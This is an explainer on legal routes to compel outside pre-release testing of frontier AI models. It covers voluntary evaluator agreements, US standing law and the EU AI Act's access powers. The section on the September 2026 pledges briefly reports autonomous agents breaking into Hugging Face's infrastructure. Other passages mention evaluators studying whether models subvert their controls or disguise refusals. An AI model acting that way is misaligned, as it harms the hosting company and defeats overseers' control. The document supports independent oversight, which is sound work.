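# Giving Outside Evaluators a Legal Right to Test Frontier AI Models Before Release

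## What it means to compel access before release

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A few companies, known as developers, train them and decide when to release them to the public. Before release, some developers let outside specialists test a model for dangerous abilities, such as giving useful help with a cyberattack or with making a biological weapon. The developer invites the specialists, negotiates the terms and can refuse outside testing altogether. Under compelled access, the law would require the developer to let someone from outside test the model before release, whether or not the developer agreed. Proposals differ considerably in who would do the testing and who could act if the developer refused.

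The proposals respond to a complaint that is a few years old. When the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked the public about AI accountability, commenters said that lack of access to the components of AI systems was one of the chief barriers to it. In March 2024 NTIA published *Facilitate Appropriate Access to AI Systems For Evaluation*. The agency saw a role for government in "facilitating" access, which is much weaker than compelling it.

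### What an outside evaluator does

An outside evaluator is independent of the developer and tests a model or examines the developer's safety practices. Examples include the private organisations METR and Apollo Research, and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

In a typical test for dangerous capabilities, the developer opens a connection to the unreleased model, and the evaluator sends it tasks and scores the answers. The evaluator wants to know what the model can do, including tasks it would normally refuse. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to find out. The developer can supply a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. It can switch off the filters that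 screen questions and answers. It can also let the evaluator read the model's written reasoning, which helps to show whether a poor answer came from inability or from a disguised refusal.

Testing the public version after release is a poor substitute for testing the model beforehand. The public version's guardrails can hide how capable the underlying model is, and query limits may prevent an evaluator from running a test enough times to get a reliable result. By then, the developer has also made the release decision that the test might have informed. Early testing does sometimes lead to changes in a model. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that AISI and CAISI found safety issues before release, which the developers then addressed.

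In practice, outside evaluators get little time. They had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, according to Charnock and colleagues. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually have no time to design new tests or repeat ones that failed, so they tend to find the obvious problems.

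Evaluators also differ in how much of the model they can see. Black-box access means that the evaluator can only send queries and read the answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals, such as the probability it gave to each possible next word. White-box access gives the evaluator full access to the weights (the numbers fixed by training), the activations (the values the model computes while processing an input) and the architecture. The boundaries are not firm. Charnock and colleagues count reading a model's reasoning as black-box access, but it fits better under grey-box because it shows the evaluator something of how the model reached its answer. A law that used these labels without defining them would invite a dispute over which one covers access to the model's reasoning.

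### What "before release" covers

Release usually means that the public, or at least paying customers, can use the model. A developer has a working model well before then, and its staff can use the model for research or writing code while they are still adjusting it, building safeguards and preparing the product. Some models are never released. Brundage and colleagues note that a developer might use certain dangerous systems only internally, or offer versions with fewer guardrails only to selected customers.

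One broad definition counts a system as deployed once the company makes it available for direct, economically relevant use by anyone, inside the company or outside. Harm can arise even when a model never reaches an external product. "Before release" and "before deployment" can therefore refer to different dates for the same model, and a developer may have used a model internally for some time before an evaluator with "pre-release" access first sees it. A duty triggered only by release would never apply to a model the developer keeps internal.

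Developers keep changing a model until the day of release, and Charnock and colleagues warn that over a 20-day test, the version evaluators have may become too different from the one the public gets. Starting the test later would reduce this difference but leave little time to act on the findings.

### Being entitled to access and being entitled to sue

A proposal to give evaluators "legal standing" can mean that they are entitled to test a developer's model, or that they have standing in the lawyer's sense and can bring a matter before a court. A statute might grant the first without the second by requiring developers to admit evaluators but leaving enforcement to a regulator or an attorney general. An evaluator wrongly turned away could then only complain to that authority.

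In the United States, a legislature cannot close this gap just by writing that the evaluator may sue. According to the Federal Judicial Center's *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (2020), a short guide to the leading 1992 case, federal courts require the party suing to have a concrete injury that is actual or imminent, is traceable to the defendant's conduct, and is likely to be remedied by a ruling. In *Lujan*, environmental groups challenged a rule on protected species under a statute that allowed "any person" to sue. The Supreme Court held that they lacked standing because they had shown no imminent injury of their own.

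That dispute was with the government, but in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), where consumers sued a credit bureau over errors in its files, the US Supreme Court applied the requirement to a claim against a private company. The Court wrote, "An injury in law is not an injury in fact." *Standing and Privacy Harms*, a critique of the decision, points out that plaintiffs who had not shown concrete harm from the errors lost their standing even though Congress had expressly given them a right to sue and a jury had found the company at fault. An evaluator suing in federal court over a refusal of access would have to show that the refusal harmed it in some way beyond breaching the statute.

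European law offers a more favorable precedent, though from another field. Article 40(12) of the EU's Digital Services Act covers researchers' access to public data on large online platforms. Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin non-profit, asked X for such data to study the Hungarian parliamentary elections, and X refused. Hausfeld's *Data access under the DSA*, an account by the law firm that helped bring the case, reports that the group won before the Berlin Court of Appeal. According to Tech Policy Press' *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*, the ruling confirms that the provision gives researchers a "subjective right", meaning their own right that they can enforce themselves, and that they can sue in the country where they are based. heise online's *Data access for researchers* describes an earlier setback in the group's litigation against X, when the Berlin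 Regional Court ordered X to provide data but overturned the order after an oral hearing. The precedent also concerns public posts, which are much less sensitive than an unreleased model.

### Four legal forms

A law or contract can arrange access in four basic ways.

| Legal form | Who can demand access | Who can refuse | Who can go to court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary access agreement | Nobody, until both sides sign; then the evaluator, within the agreed terms | Either side, before signing | Either side, for breach of contract |
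| Duty to hire an evaluator | The state can insist that the developer hire someone; the evaluator has only what its contract gives it | The developer can turn down any one evaluator, but not all of them; an evaluator can decline the work | The public enforcer; the evaluator only over its contract |
| Regulator's power | The regulator | The developer has no lawful refusal if the demand is valid | The regulator, to enforce; the developer, to contest the demand |
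| Evaluator's own right | Any evaluator that meets the conditions in the law | Nobody, once the evaluator qualifies | The evaluator, to enforce; the developer, to contest the claim |

A *voluntary access agreement* might read: "The developer will give the evaluator access to the model for 15 working days before release, on the terms in the schedule." The law holds the parties only to what they have signed, so a developer that disliked an evaluator's last report can refuse to sign again. Outside evaluators get access this way today, and the US and British government institutes also test models by agreement. Brundage and colleagues describe the private arrangements as custom contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and say developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

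A *duty to hire an evaluator* might read: "A developer shall not release a frontier model until an independent body has assessed it and delivered a report." The developer owes this duty to the state. It must give some evaluator access, but no particular evaluator gains a right to it. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes a bill of this kind, the FRONTIER Act in the US House of Representatives, under which developers would submit to review by independent verification organizations. The weakness of such a duty is that the developer may pick the most lenient evaluator. To prevent this, Brundage and colleagues want standardized terms of engagement.

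A law giving a *regulator's power* could read, "The authority may require a developer to give it access to a frontier model, and may appoint independent experts to test the model on its behalf." *Article 92* of the EU's AI Act follows this pattern, with the European Commission as the authority and fines for a developer that fails to provide access. The developer does not choose the experts. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which lays down the procedure, it may submit reasoned observations against an expert but has no veto. The experts act under the authority's power and have none of their own. An evaluator that suspects a problem with a model cannot start the process unless the authority decides to act, and if the developer delays, the authority also decides how to respond.

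An *evaluator's own right* might read: "An accredited evaluator is entitled to test a frontier model before its release, and may apply to the court for an order requiring the developer to give access." As of early October 2026, no law in force appears to give private evaluators this right over unreleased AI models. The closest familiar parallel is in company law, where the UK's *Companies Act 2006* gives a company's auditor "a right of access at all times to the company's books, accounts and vouchers". Anyone who fails to answer an auditor's request for information without delay commits an offence, unless answering was not reasonably practicable. Part 16 of the Act also preserves any right the auditor has to seek an injunction, a court order to comply.

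The statute gives this right only to "an auditor of a company", so an accounting firm that has not been appointed cannot demand the company's records. A legislature could take the same approach to AI by requiring developers to hire an evaluator and giving strong rights to whichever one they hire. The Berlin case went further, since nobody had appointed the researchers who sued X.

### Evaluations and audits

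An evaluation tests a model to find out what it can do or how it behaves. An audit checks whether a developer's practices meet a stated standard or the developer's own published commitments. Suppose a company's safety policy promises a test for biological-weapons risk before every release. An evaluator would run such a test. An auditor could establish from records and interviews that the company had run its test and that the right person had approved the result, without testing the model. If the policy required only a weak test, the company could run one and still pass the audit.

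An audit is more than a cheaper evaluation because it can examine things that a test of the model will not show, such as whether an outsider could steal its weights or whether managers pressed the safety team to sign off early. Brundage and colleagues argue for examining the whole company for reasons like these. Auditors can also check claims that evaluators have to take on trust. Charnock and colleagues mention a case in which OpenAI gave METR an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. An auditor with access to those results could have checked that claim.

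The words "evaluation", "audit" and "testing" don't reliably show what a law or proposal requires. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses a model or the organisation behind it, and the audits they propose would include deep access to non-public information about the models. Legislators and journalists use the terms even more loosely. The FRONTIER Act has "Independent Evaluation" in its full title, but its sponsors' summary refers to "independent audits", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* uses "audits" in the headline but says companies would submit their technology to third-party reviews. None of these terms shows whether anyone outside the company would get direct access to a model.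 Laws described publicly as requiring "independent testing" often require only an audit, and the way to tell is to check the law's text for what the outside body must do and what the developer must hand over.

### Compute and capability thresholds

No proposal covers every AI model, so each must specify which models the duty applies to. A compute threshold covers models whose training used more than a set number of arithmetic operations. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations. Developers can estimate the number before training ends, which makes the rule easy to apply in advance, but the number is only an indirect measure of what a model can do. The European Commission may therefore update the threshold and designate additional models based on criteria such as capability evaluations or the number of users.

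A capability threshold applies extra duties once a model reaches a defined level of dangerous ability, such as in cyberattack or biology. This tracks risk more closely than a computing-power threshold does. Brundage and colleagues define the frontier by capability for the same reason, counting models no more than a year behind the state of the art. But someone must test a model to learn whether it has reached the defined level, and if the right to test begins only at that level, the developer runs the first test itself.

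## Access by voluntary agreement

A few voluntary arrangements now go well beyond a short test before launch, but most follow the same basic steps.

### From invitation to publication

The developer picks the evaluator and tells it when a model will be ready. A policy head at Palisade Research said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. The two sides also agree on confidentiality. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes a contract under which an evaluator may not publish confidential information without the developer's consent. Technology companies routinely ask this of the firms they work with, but the clause matters more for an evaluator because the confidential material may be its evidence that a model is dangerous.

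The developer then supplies a version of the model. Apollo Research explained in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that, until recently, evaluators often received the final checkpoint, the version saved at the end of training, shortly before release. Some evaluators had to work with an earlier version. The Alignment Research Center, from which METR later split off, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 before its launch in 2023. According to a passage quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, the center said it could not reliably judge the launched model's risky abilities without testing the final version and doing some additional training of its own.

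After the test, the evaluator shows the developer a draft. The developer checks it for trade secrets and details that would help an attacker, and may ask for cuts. It may also want time to fix the problems the evaluator found. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI included such a repair period among its seven principles for outside assessors. Some evaluators then post the full report on their own websites. Otherwise the public depends on the system card, the document a developer issues with a new model, and this card can contain little about how the evaluators reached their results.

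### Government testers without statutory powers

CAISI, the US government's testing center, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. CAISI announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

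The agreements cover testing before public release, assessments afterwards and other research. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that developers often supply models with reduced or removed safeguards so CAISI can examine abilities that matter for national security. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and some testing can happen in classified environments. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. NIST gave no breakdown, so it is unclear how many tests came before a release, how long they lasted or how often a developer changed a model as a result.

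The Next Web pointed out that no statute underlies the agreements and that the companies can withdraw at any time. CAISI cannot demand a model, or delay or block its release. A company that found dangerous abilities in its own model could release it without submitting it. The outlet also described the agreements as voluntary commitments rather than contracts. If that is right, CAISI is in a weaker legal position than a private evaluator, who can sue over a broken contract.

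President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a review of "covered frontier models" before release, but the review is also voluntary, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026).

The UK AI Security Institute also depends on developers' consent. The safety fixes that followed early tests by the institute and CAISI came from cooperation. A developer that refused access would face political pressure rather than a court order.

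### The pledges of September 2026

In July 2026 autonomous agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research argued that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. It called for embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work inside the developer with the same access as its employees.

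Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made a pledge of this kind on 12 September. He presented it as the first step in a plan to slow AI progress, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. He also said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match Anthropic and spoke of "employee-like access". Anthropic soon named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, although the two companies had not yet agreed what Faculty could see and how it would report.

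Evaluators set out their own conditions in a public letter that more than 200 researchers signed. They asked for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

On 29 September President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document of voluntary commitments. The companies pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. A company could meet that commitment by having an auditor examine its procedures, without letting any outsider test an unreleased model. Reuters noted that the Accord did not say how the reviews should work. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but an evaluator could not enforce it in court.

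### What the developers had done by December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI still had to negotiate the details, and publication was the hardest part. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October Anthropic had reportedly softened its position toward some evaluators. Anthropic said this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

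On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require narrow redactions, and METR can dispute those in public as long as it does not reveal what they cover. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's employees may talk to the team as they would to a colleague working on similar risks, except about customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. The evaluators may also work for other companies, so Anthropic excluded architecture for fear of leaks. For the same reason, METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded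 team's work.

Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, but conceded that the parallel was imperfect. One large difference is that bank examiners have a regulator's legal powers, while METR is there at Anthropic's invitation.

METR's terms are also the best Anthropic offers. Anthropic has three tiers of access, and in October METR was the only evaluator in the highest tier. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

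OpenAI followed on 16 November. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, the non-profit laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. Their tasks differ:

- Six people from Apollo Research are to spend four months examining whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and whether anyone would notice, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
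- METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results.
- Transluce is to review the tests that OpenAI itself uses to check its models for deception and similar behaviour.
- Goodfire is to analyse models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

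At the start of December 2026, these arrangements were too new to judge by their results. Transluce's six weeks were due to begin that month, and Apollo Research's four months would run until at least March 2027. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the agreements because nobody had forced OpenAI to make them, but concluded that their terms did not meet Altman's commitment. The clearest support for that view is Transluce's own description of its access, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, as "not comparable" to that of an employee.

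### How developers have used their control over the terms

The time allowed for testing is often short. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI to test the Astra model for five business days before its release. It narrowed its assessment to fit but received only four, according to its disclosure, which NPR reported. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio had no obvious remedy for the lost day, since a developer that controls the release date can let the testing period expire.

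Developers can also extend the time they give evaluators. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI invited METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, to investigate on site for two days. The visit grew to six days over three trips. The investigators received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last trip, after pointing out gaps in the data. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they also had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

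The depth of access varies just as much. Transluce will see a few of OpenAI's models, including at least one that exists only inside the company, and can read their unedited reasoning. It may ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to agree. Transluce can then report which requests OpenAI declined and how the refusals affected its conclusions. That should discourage arbitrary refusals, although it would not supply the missing evidence.

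Apollo Research's contact with OpenAI employees is also limited. It may interview employees on a list kept by OpenAI. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee with a private concern might well stay silent under that rule. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, also objected that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to people not on the list.

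A narrow scope can leave important questions unexamined even when evaluators have deep access. METR had proposed a method for assessing the worst plausible outcomes from a developer's AI agents, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the work it had agreed to would be "less expansive." METR can set its own priorities within the selected training run, but it would learn little there about problems in other runs. Anthropic asked SecureBio to review only one chapter of its August risk report, the one on chemical and biological weapons.

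The restrictions on publication are the most detailed. OpenAI may ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce may not publish any results about models that remain internal. If Transluce found a serious danger in such a model, it would have to leave the findings out of its public report, but the full findings would go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, are somewhat different. OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo Research may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently, but it can tell readers when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

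A developer can influence a report without demanding any particular change. METR and Redwood revised the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report after feedback from OpenAI, which also redacted non-public information. They stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But they also said that when drafting, editing and redacting, they took account of the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. This is probably the best evidence of how a developer's control over renewing access affects what evaluators publish. None of the cases described here involves a developer dropping an evaluator over a harsh report, but an evaluator that expects this may soften its report in advance.

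The prospect of better access can have a similar effect. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the current review. Transluce and OpenAI intend to arrange a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. Each evaluator therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer it is still assessing. This adds to the other conflicts of interest common in this small field.

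### What agreements do well

Voluntary agreements provide access faster than legislation. METR staff were working inside Anthropic less than five weeks after Amodei's pledge, and few legislatures could pass a law in that time. CAISI had access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for almost two years before its May 2026 announcement, and that access required no new legislation from Congress.

Voluntary agreements also let trust build. When METR reviewed a risk report by Anthropic in 2025, the company shared unredacted internal material, answered written questions and let METR interview key employees. METR reviewed several more of Anthropic's risk reports before it received desks and laptops. A developer has good reason to show more to an evaluator it has seen handle secrets carefully. If the law compelled access, the developer might give only what the statute required and have its lawyers check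 every request.

Some of this cooperation would be difficult to write into law, because a statute can require a company to produce documents and make staff available but can do little to make those staff forthcoming. An evaluator investigating strange behaviour may need an engineer to explain an undocumented tool, or a training record that nobody knew was relevant when the work began. Anthropic's employees can help METR with these things the way they would help a colleague.

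Voluntary agreements can also change as the science does. NIST said that CAISI's agreements were flexible enough to respond to rapid advances in AI. Transluce described its six weeks at OpenAI as a pilot and expects to learn from it before a larger assessment. This flexibility matters because nobody yet knows how best to evaluate systems of many cooperating agents. A law that prescribed today's methods in detail could require developers to keep running tests that are no longer informative.

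The agreements may not be entirely voluntary, which would weaken the case for relying on them. The Next Web argued that companies joined CAISI's program partly to show cooperation before the government could compel it. OpenAI has said that its embedded assessments support its commitments under the Accord. If developers cooperate partly because they fear legislation, the access they give now is weak evidence of what they would give once that threat had passed.

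### An agreement and a statute, clause by clause

The middle column below describes current practice. The right-hand column shows what a legislature could provide, depending on which form of duty it chose.

| Clause | Voluntary agreement | Statutory duty |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Only those that sign | Every developer above the legal threshold |
| Choice of evaluator | The developer chooses, and may also approve individual staff | The law sets the qualifications; a regulator may make the appointment |
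| Time for testing | The parties negotiate it, and the developer can cut it short | The law can set a minimum and prohibit release until it has passed |
| Version of the model | The developer decides, and sometimes removes safeguards to help the evaluator | The law must define the version in advance; a loose definition invites a less useful one |
| Requests for more access | The developer decides | A regulator or court can decide |
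| Talking to employees | Anthropic allows METR broad contact; OpenAI keeps a list for Apollo Research | The law can guarantee private interviews and protect those who speak |
| Publication | Terms range from full approval rights to narrow redactions | The law can limit the grounds for redaction and send the full report to a regulator |
| Effect on release | None, unless the developer agrees to wait | The law can make release depend on a completed test |
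| Disputes | Transluce can go to OpenAI's executives and then to a board committee | A regulator or court can impose a decision |
| Changes to the terms | The parties can agree on them within days | The legislature must amend the law, or a regulator must issue new rules |
| Renewal | The developer can decline | The duty lasts until the legislature repeals it |

A legislature could fix the minimum testing time and the grounds for redaction by statute, and leave equipment, workspace and methods to an agreement between the developer and the evaluator. If the two could not agree, the statutory minimum would apply. This would strengthen the evaluator's position in negotiations even if nobody went to court. An evaluator that rejects a developer's offer today usually gets no access, so it has a strong reason to accept an offer of four days. If the statute guaranteed 20 days, the evaluator could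 reject that offer and still get access.

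## Compelled access under EU law

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has allowed the European Commission to order a developer to open a model for testing. The Commission exercises this power through its AI Office. National authorities enforce much of the rest of the Act, but the Commission has exclusive jurisdiction over general-purpose models, as the law firm Orrick (2024) noted. An evaluator that fails to persuade the Commission to order access therefore cannot turn to a national regulator instead.

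### The two grounds for an evaluation

Under Article 92, the AI Office may evaluate a model for either of two purposes, but it must first consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states.

The AI Office may evaluate a model to check whether its developer is complying with the EU AI Act, but only if the Commission has already requested information under Article 91 and the answer was insufficient. The Commission can request the documentation that the Act requires developers to draw up, and anything else it needs to assess compliance. A developer that answers fully can postpone a compliance evaluation and perhaps avoid it.

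The AI Office may also investigate systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm that the abilities of the most capable models could cause. It does not have to request information first. The Act mentions one likely prompt, a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts whom the Commission appointed in June 2026, but the AI Office can act without one.

Under *Article 90*, the panel can issue an alert when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for classification as a systemic-risk model. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which governs the panel, requires a simple majority of its members, so at least 31 of the 60 must agree. Once the alert is complete, the AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to act or close it,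 or longer if it asks the panel for more evidence. Evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a release, so an alert sent on the day they heard about a model could still be pending on launch day.

### From dialogue to access

Before requesting access, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards. The Act does not require this step, but the AI Office will probably take it in most cases. The AI Office calls its existing, less formal compliance dialogues "a first tool of choice" in the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*.

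If dialogue fails, the Commission can adopt a decision requesting access. Article 92 requires the request to state its legal basis, its purpose and reasons, the period for providing access and the fines for failing to do so. Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 also requires the Commission to specify the technical means, tools, components and conditions of access, and allows it to set minimum requirements for performance, latency and throughput. Without such minimums, a developer could formally comply by providing a connection too slow to run thousands of test tasks.

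Under the regulation, the Commission can ask for access to a model's source code, weights and hosting infrastructure, and for the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while someone is interacting with it. It can ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have, and the wording allows for more. A Commission decision could also cover model architecture, which is excluded from METR's arrangement with Anthropic, the most generous of the voluntary ones.

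The main limit is that the access must be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation. If the stated purpose were to check whether a model refuses requests for help with weapons, a developer could reasonably object to handing over the weights. That objection would be much weaker if the purpose were to find out what the model could do after someone stole it and removed its safeguards. The Commission's lawyers therefore have to think about the tests before they write the request, because a narrow purpose could restrict the evaluators later.

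The Commission may also require the developer to disable logging that could track the Commission's use of the model, as far as necessary to protect the evaluation. A developer that can read the evaluators' queries might work out what they are looking for and adjust the model or its filters before the test ends. Voluntary agreements rarely offer this protection because the evaluator usually works through the developer's own systems.

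Neither the Act nor the regulation sets a standard number of days for providing access. The Commission sets the time limit in each decision, and the developer must also act "without undue delay". The time limit starts running on the next working day. A developer can ask for an extension before the limit expires, and the Commission then considers whether the delay would harm the investigation. Neither law sets a minimum testing period, although the Commission can set one in practice through the conditions of its decision.

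### What a refusal can cost

Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a developer that intentionally or negligently fails to give access. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher.

A developer that refuses to open its model can be fined up to 3% of its previous year's turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of EUR 20 billion, the maximum is EUR 600 million. For one with a turnover of EUR 200 million, 3% would be only EUR 6 million, so the maximum is EUR 15 million, or 7.5% of its turnover. The two limits are equal at a turnover of EUR 500 million.

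For a large developer, the maximum fine equals about eleven days of the previous year's revenue. A company whose sales are growing quickly would earn that amount in fewer days. The fine may also be well below the maximum, because the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement and keep the fine proportionate.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, not counting annexes. The developer can see the documents behind the findings, with other parties' secrets redacted. If it challenges the fine, the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it. The Commission generally has five years from the infringement to impose a fine, and a request for access restarts that period, up to an overall limit of ten years plus any time spent in court.

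Article 101's rules for setting amounts refer to a "periodic penalty payment", a charge that typically grows with each day of defiance, but the sentence that creates the Commission's power mentions only fines. A developer could therefore argue that the Commission has no power to impose daily penalties. Without them, a refusal leads to a fine months later, and the Commission may still not have seen the model.

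### Choosing independent experts

The Commission will probably need outside experts for most evaluations. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

Under Regulation 2026/1755, the European Commission can find experts in several ways. It can publish a call for expressions of interest and build a standing list, from which it can later appoint people without a new selection. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly or use a procurement procedure under the EU's financial rules. A standing list would be especially useful for urgent work, since a new call could take longer than the developer's whole testing period.

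To judge whether an expert is independent, the Commission considers any ownership, management, staff or resources that the expert shares with others in the industry, and any earlier appointments to evaluate models for the Commission. It also considers the expert's contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. Contracts with any provider count, so work for Anthropic is relevant to an evaluation of a Google model. The regulation does not limit this to paid work, so an unpaid agreement that lets an evaluator test a model under confidentiality terms also counts.

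This is awkward for the evaluators with the most experience testing frontier models. METR has a contract with Anthropic, and METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire have arrangements with OpenAI. If Apollo Research's pilot ends in March 2027, it will fall within the minimum look-back for any evaluation that begins before March 2028, and the Commission may look back further.

The look-back requires the Commission only to "take into account" the contracts, so it can decide that a particular one is harmless. But the Act also requires appointed experts to be independent of providers, and a developer that does not want to be tested could easily object to an evaluator that recently worked for a competitor. The Commission can end an appointment if the developer's objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the criteria. This is a high standard, and a recent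 contract alone might not satisfy it.

Under a somewhat different rule, members of the scientific panel may not be employed by a provider during their term, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. Limiting the ban to such contracts is sensible, because an academic with an ordinary chatbot subscription also has a contract with a provider.

An evaluator that wants Commission work may therefore have to turn down work from developers for a year or more. Few small non-profits could do that without another source of income, so the Commission could end up relying on academics and on firms from neighbouring fields. According to ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment*, it has already chosen a consortium to help it assess cyber risks, made up of the consultancies Capgemini, which leads it, and Wavestone, and the French national testing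 laboratory LNE. The consortium's work includes technical assessments on demand, but it is unclear whether its staff would act as appointed experts under Article 92. If they did, the look-back would apply to them too, and large consultancies often do business with AI companies.

### The right belongs to the Commission

An outside evaluator cannot apply for access under Article 92 or sue a developer for refusing it, because the developer has to answer only to the Commission. Researchers have a stronger position under the Digital Services Act, as the Berlin case against X showed.

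Several outsiders can still try to get the Commission to act.

| Who | What they can do | What the Commission or AI Office still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Issue an alert by majority vote, or seek an information request with the support of a third of its members | Whether to act on either |
| A company that builds on the model | Lodge a complaint and comment before the Commission closes any proceedings that follow | Whether to open proceedings or evaluate the model |
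| An expert the Commission has appointed | Test the model within the terms of the access decision | The scope of access, its enforcement and the appointment itself |
| Any other evaluator | Send a complaint or evidence to the AI Office | Whether to respond with an evaluation, and who carries it out |

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office has launched complaint and whistleblower tools. An evaluator with a well-documented concern could use them to persuade the Commission to investigate. Someone else might then run the tests, possibly because the evaluator's contract with the developer had raised doubts about its independence.

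### Whether the powers reach an unreleased model

The Act's wording gives little support to the report in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) that the Commission can evaluate models before release.

Article 92 applies to general-purpose AI models. The Act's definition of these models, which binds the European Commission, excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market", meaning before they are first made available in the EU. The Act also defines a provider as someone who both develops a model and places it on the market. On a plain reading, a model that a developer is still testing is not yet a general-purpose AI model under the Act, and the developer is not yet its provider. The same would apply to a model on sale in the United States but not yet in the EU.

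The exclusion can be read more narrowly. It covers models used for research, development or prototyping, which might not include a finished model awaiting launch or one that writes production code for the developer's staff every day. This argument is plausible for models in heavy internal use, but it does not change the definition of a provider, which depends on placing the model on the market.

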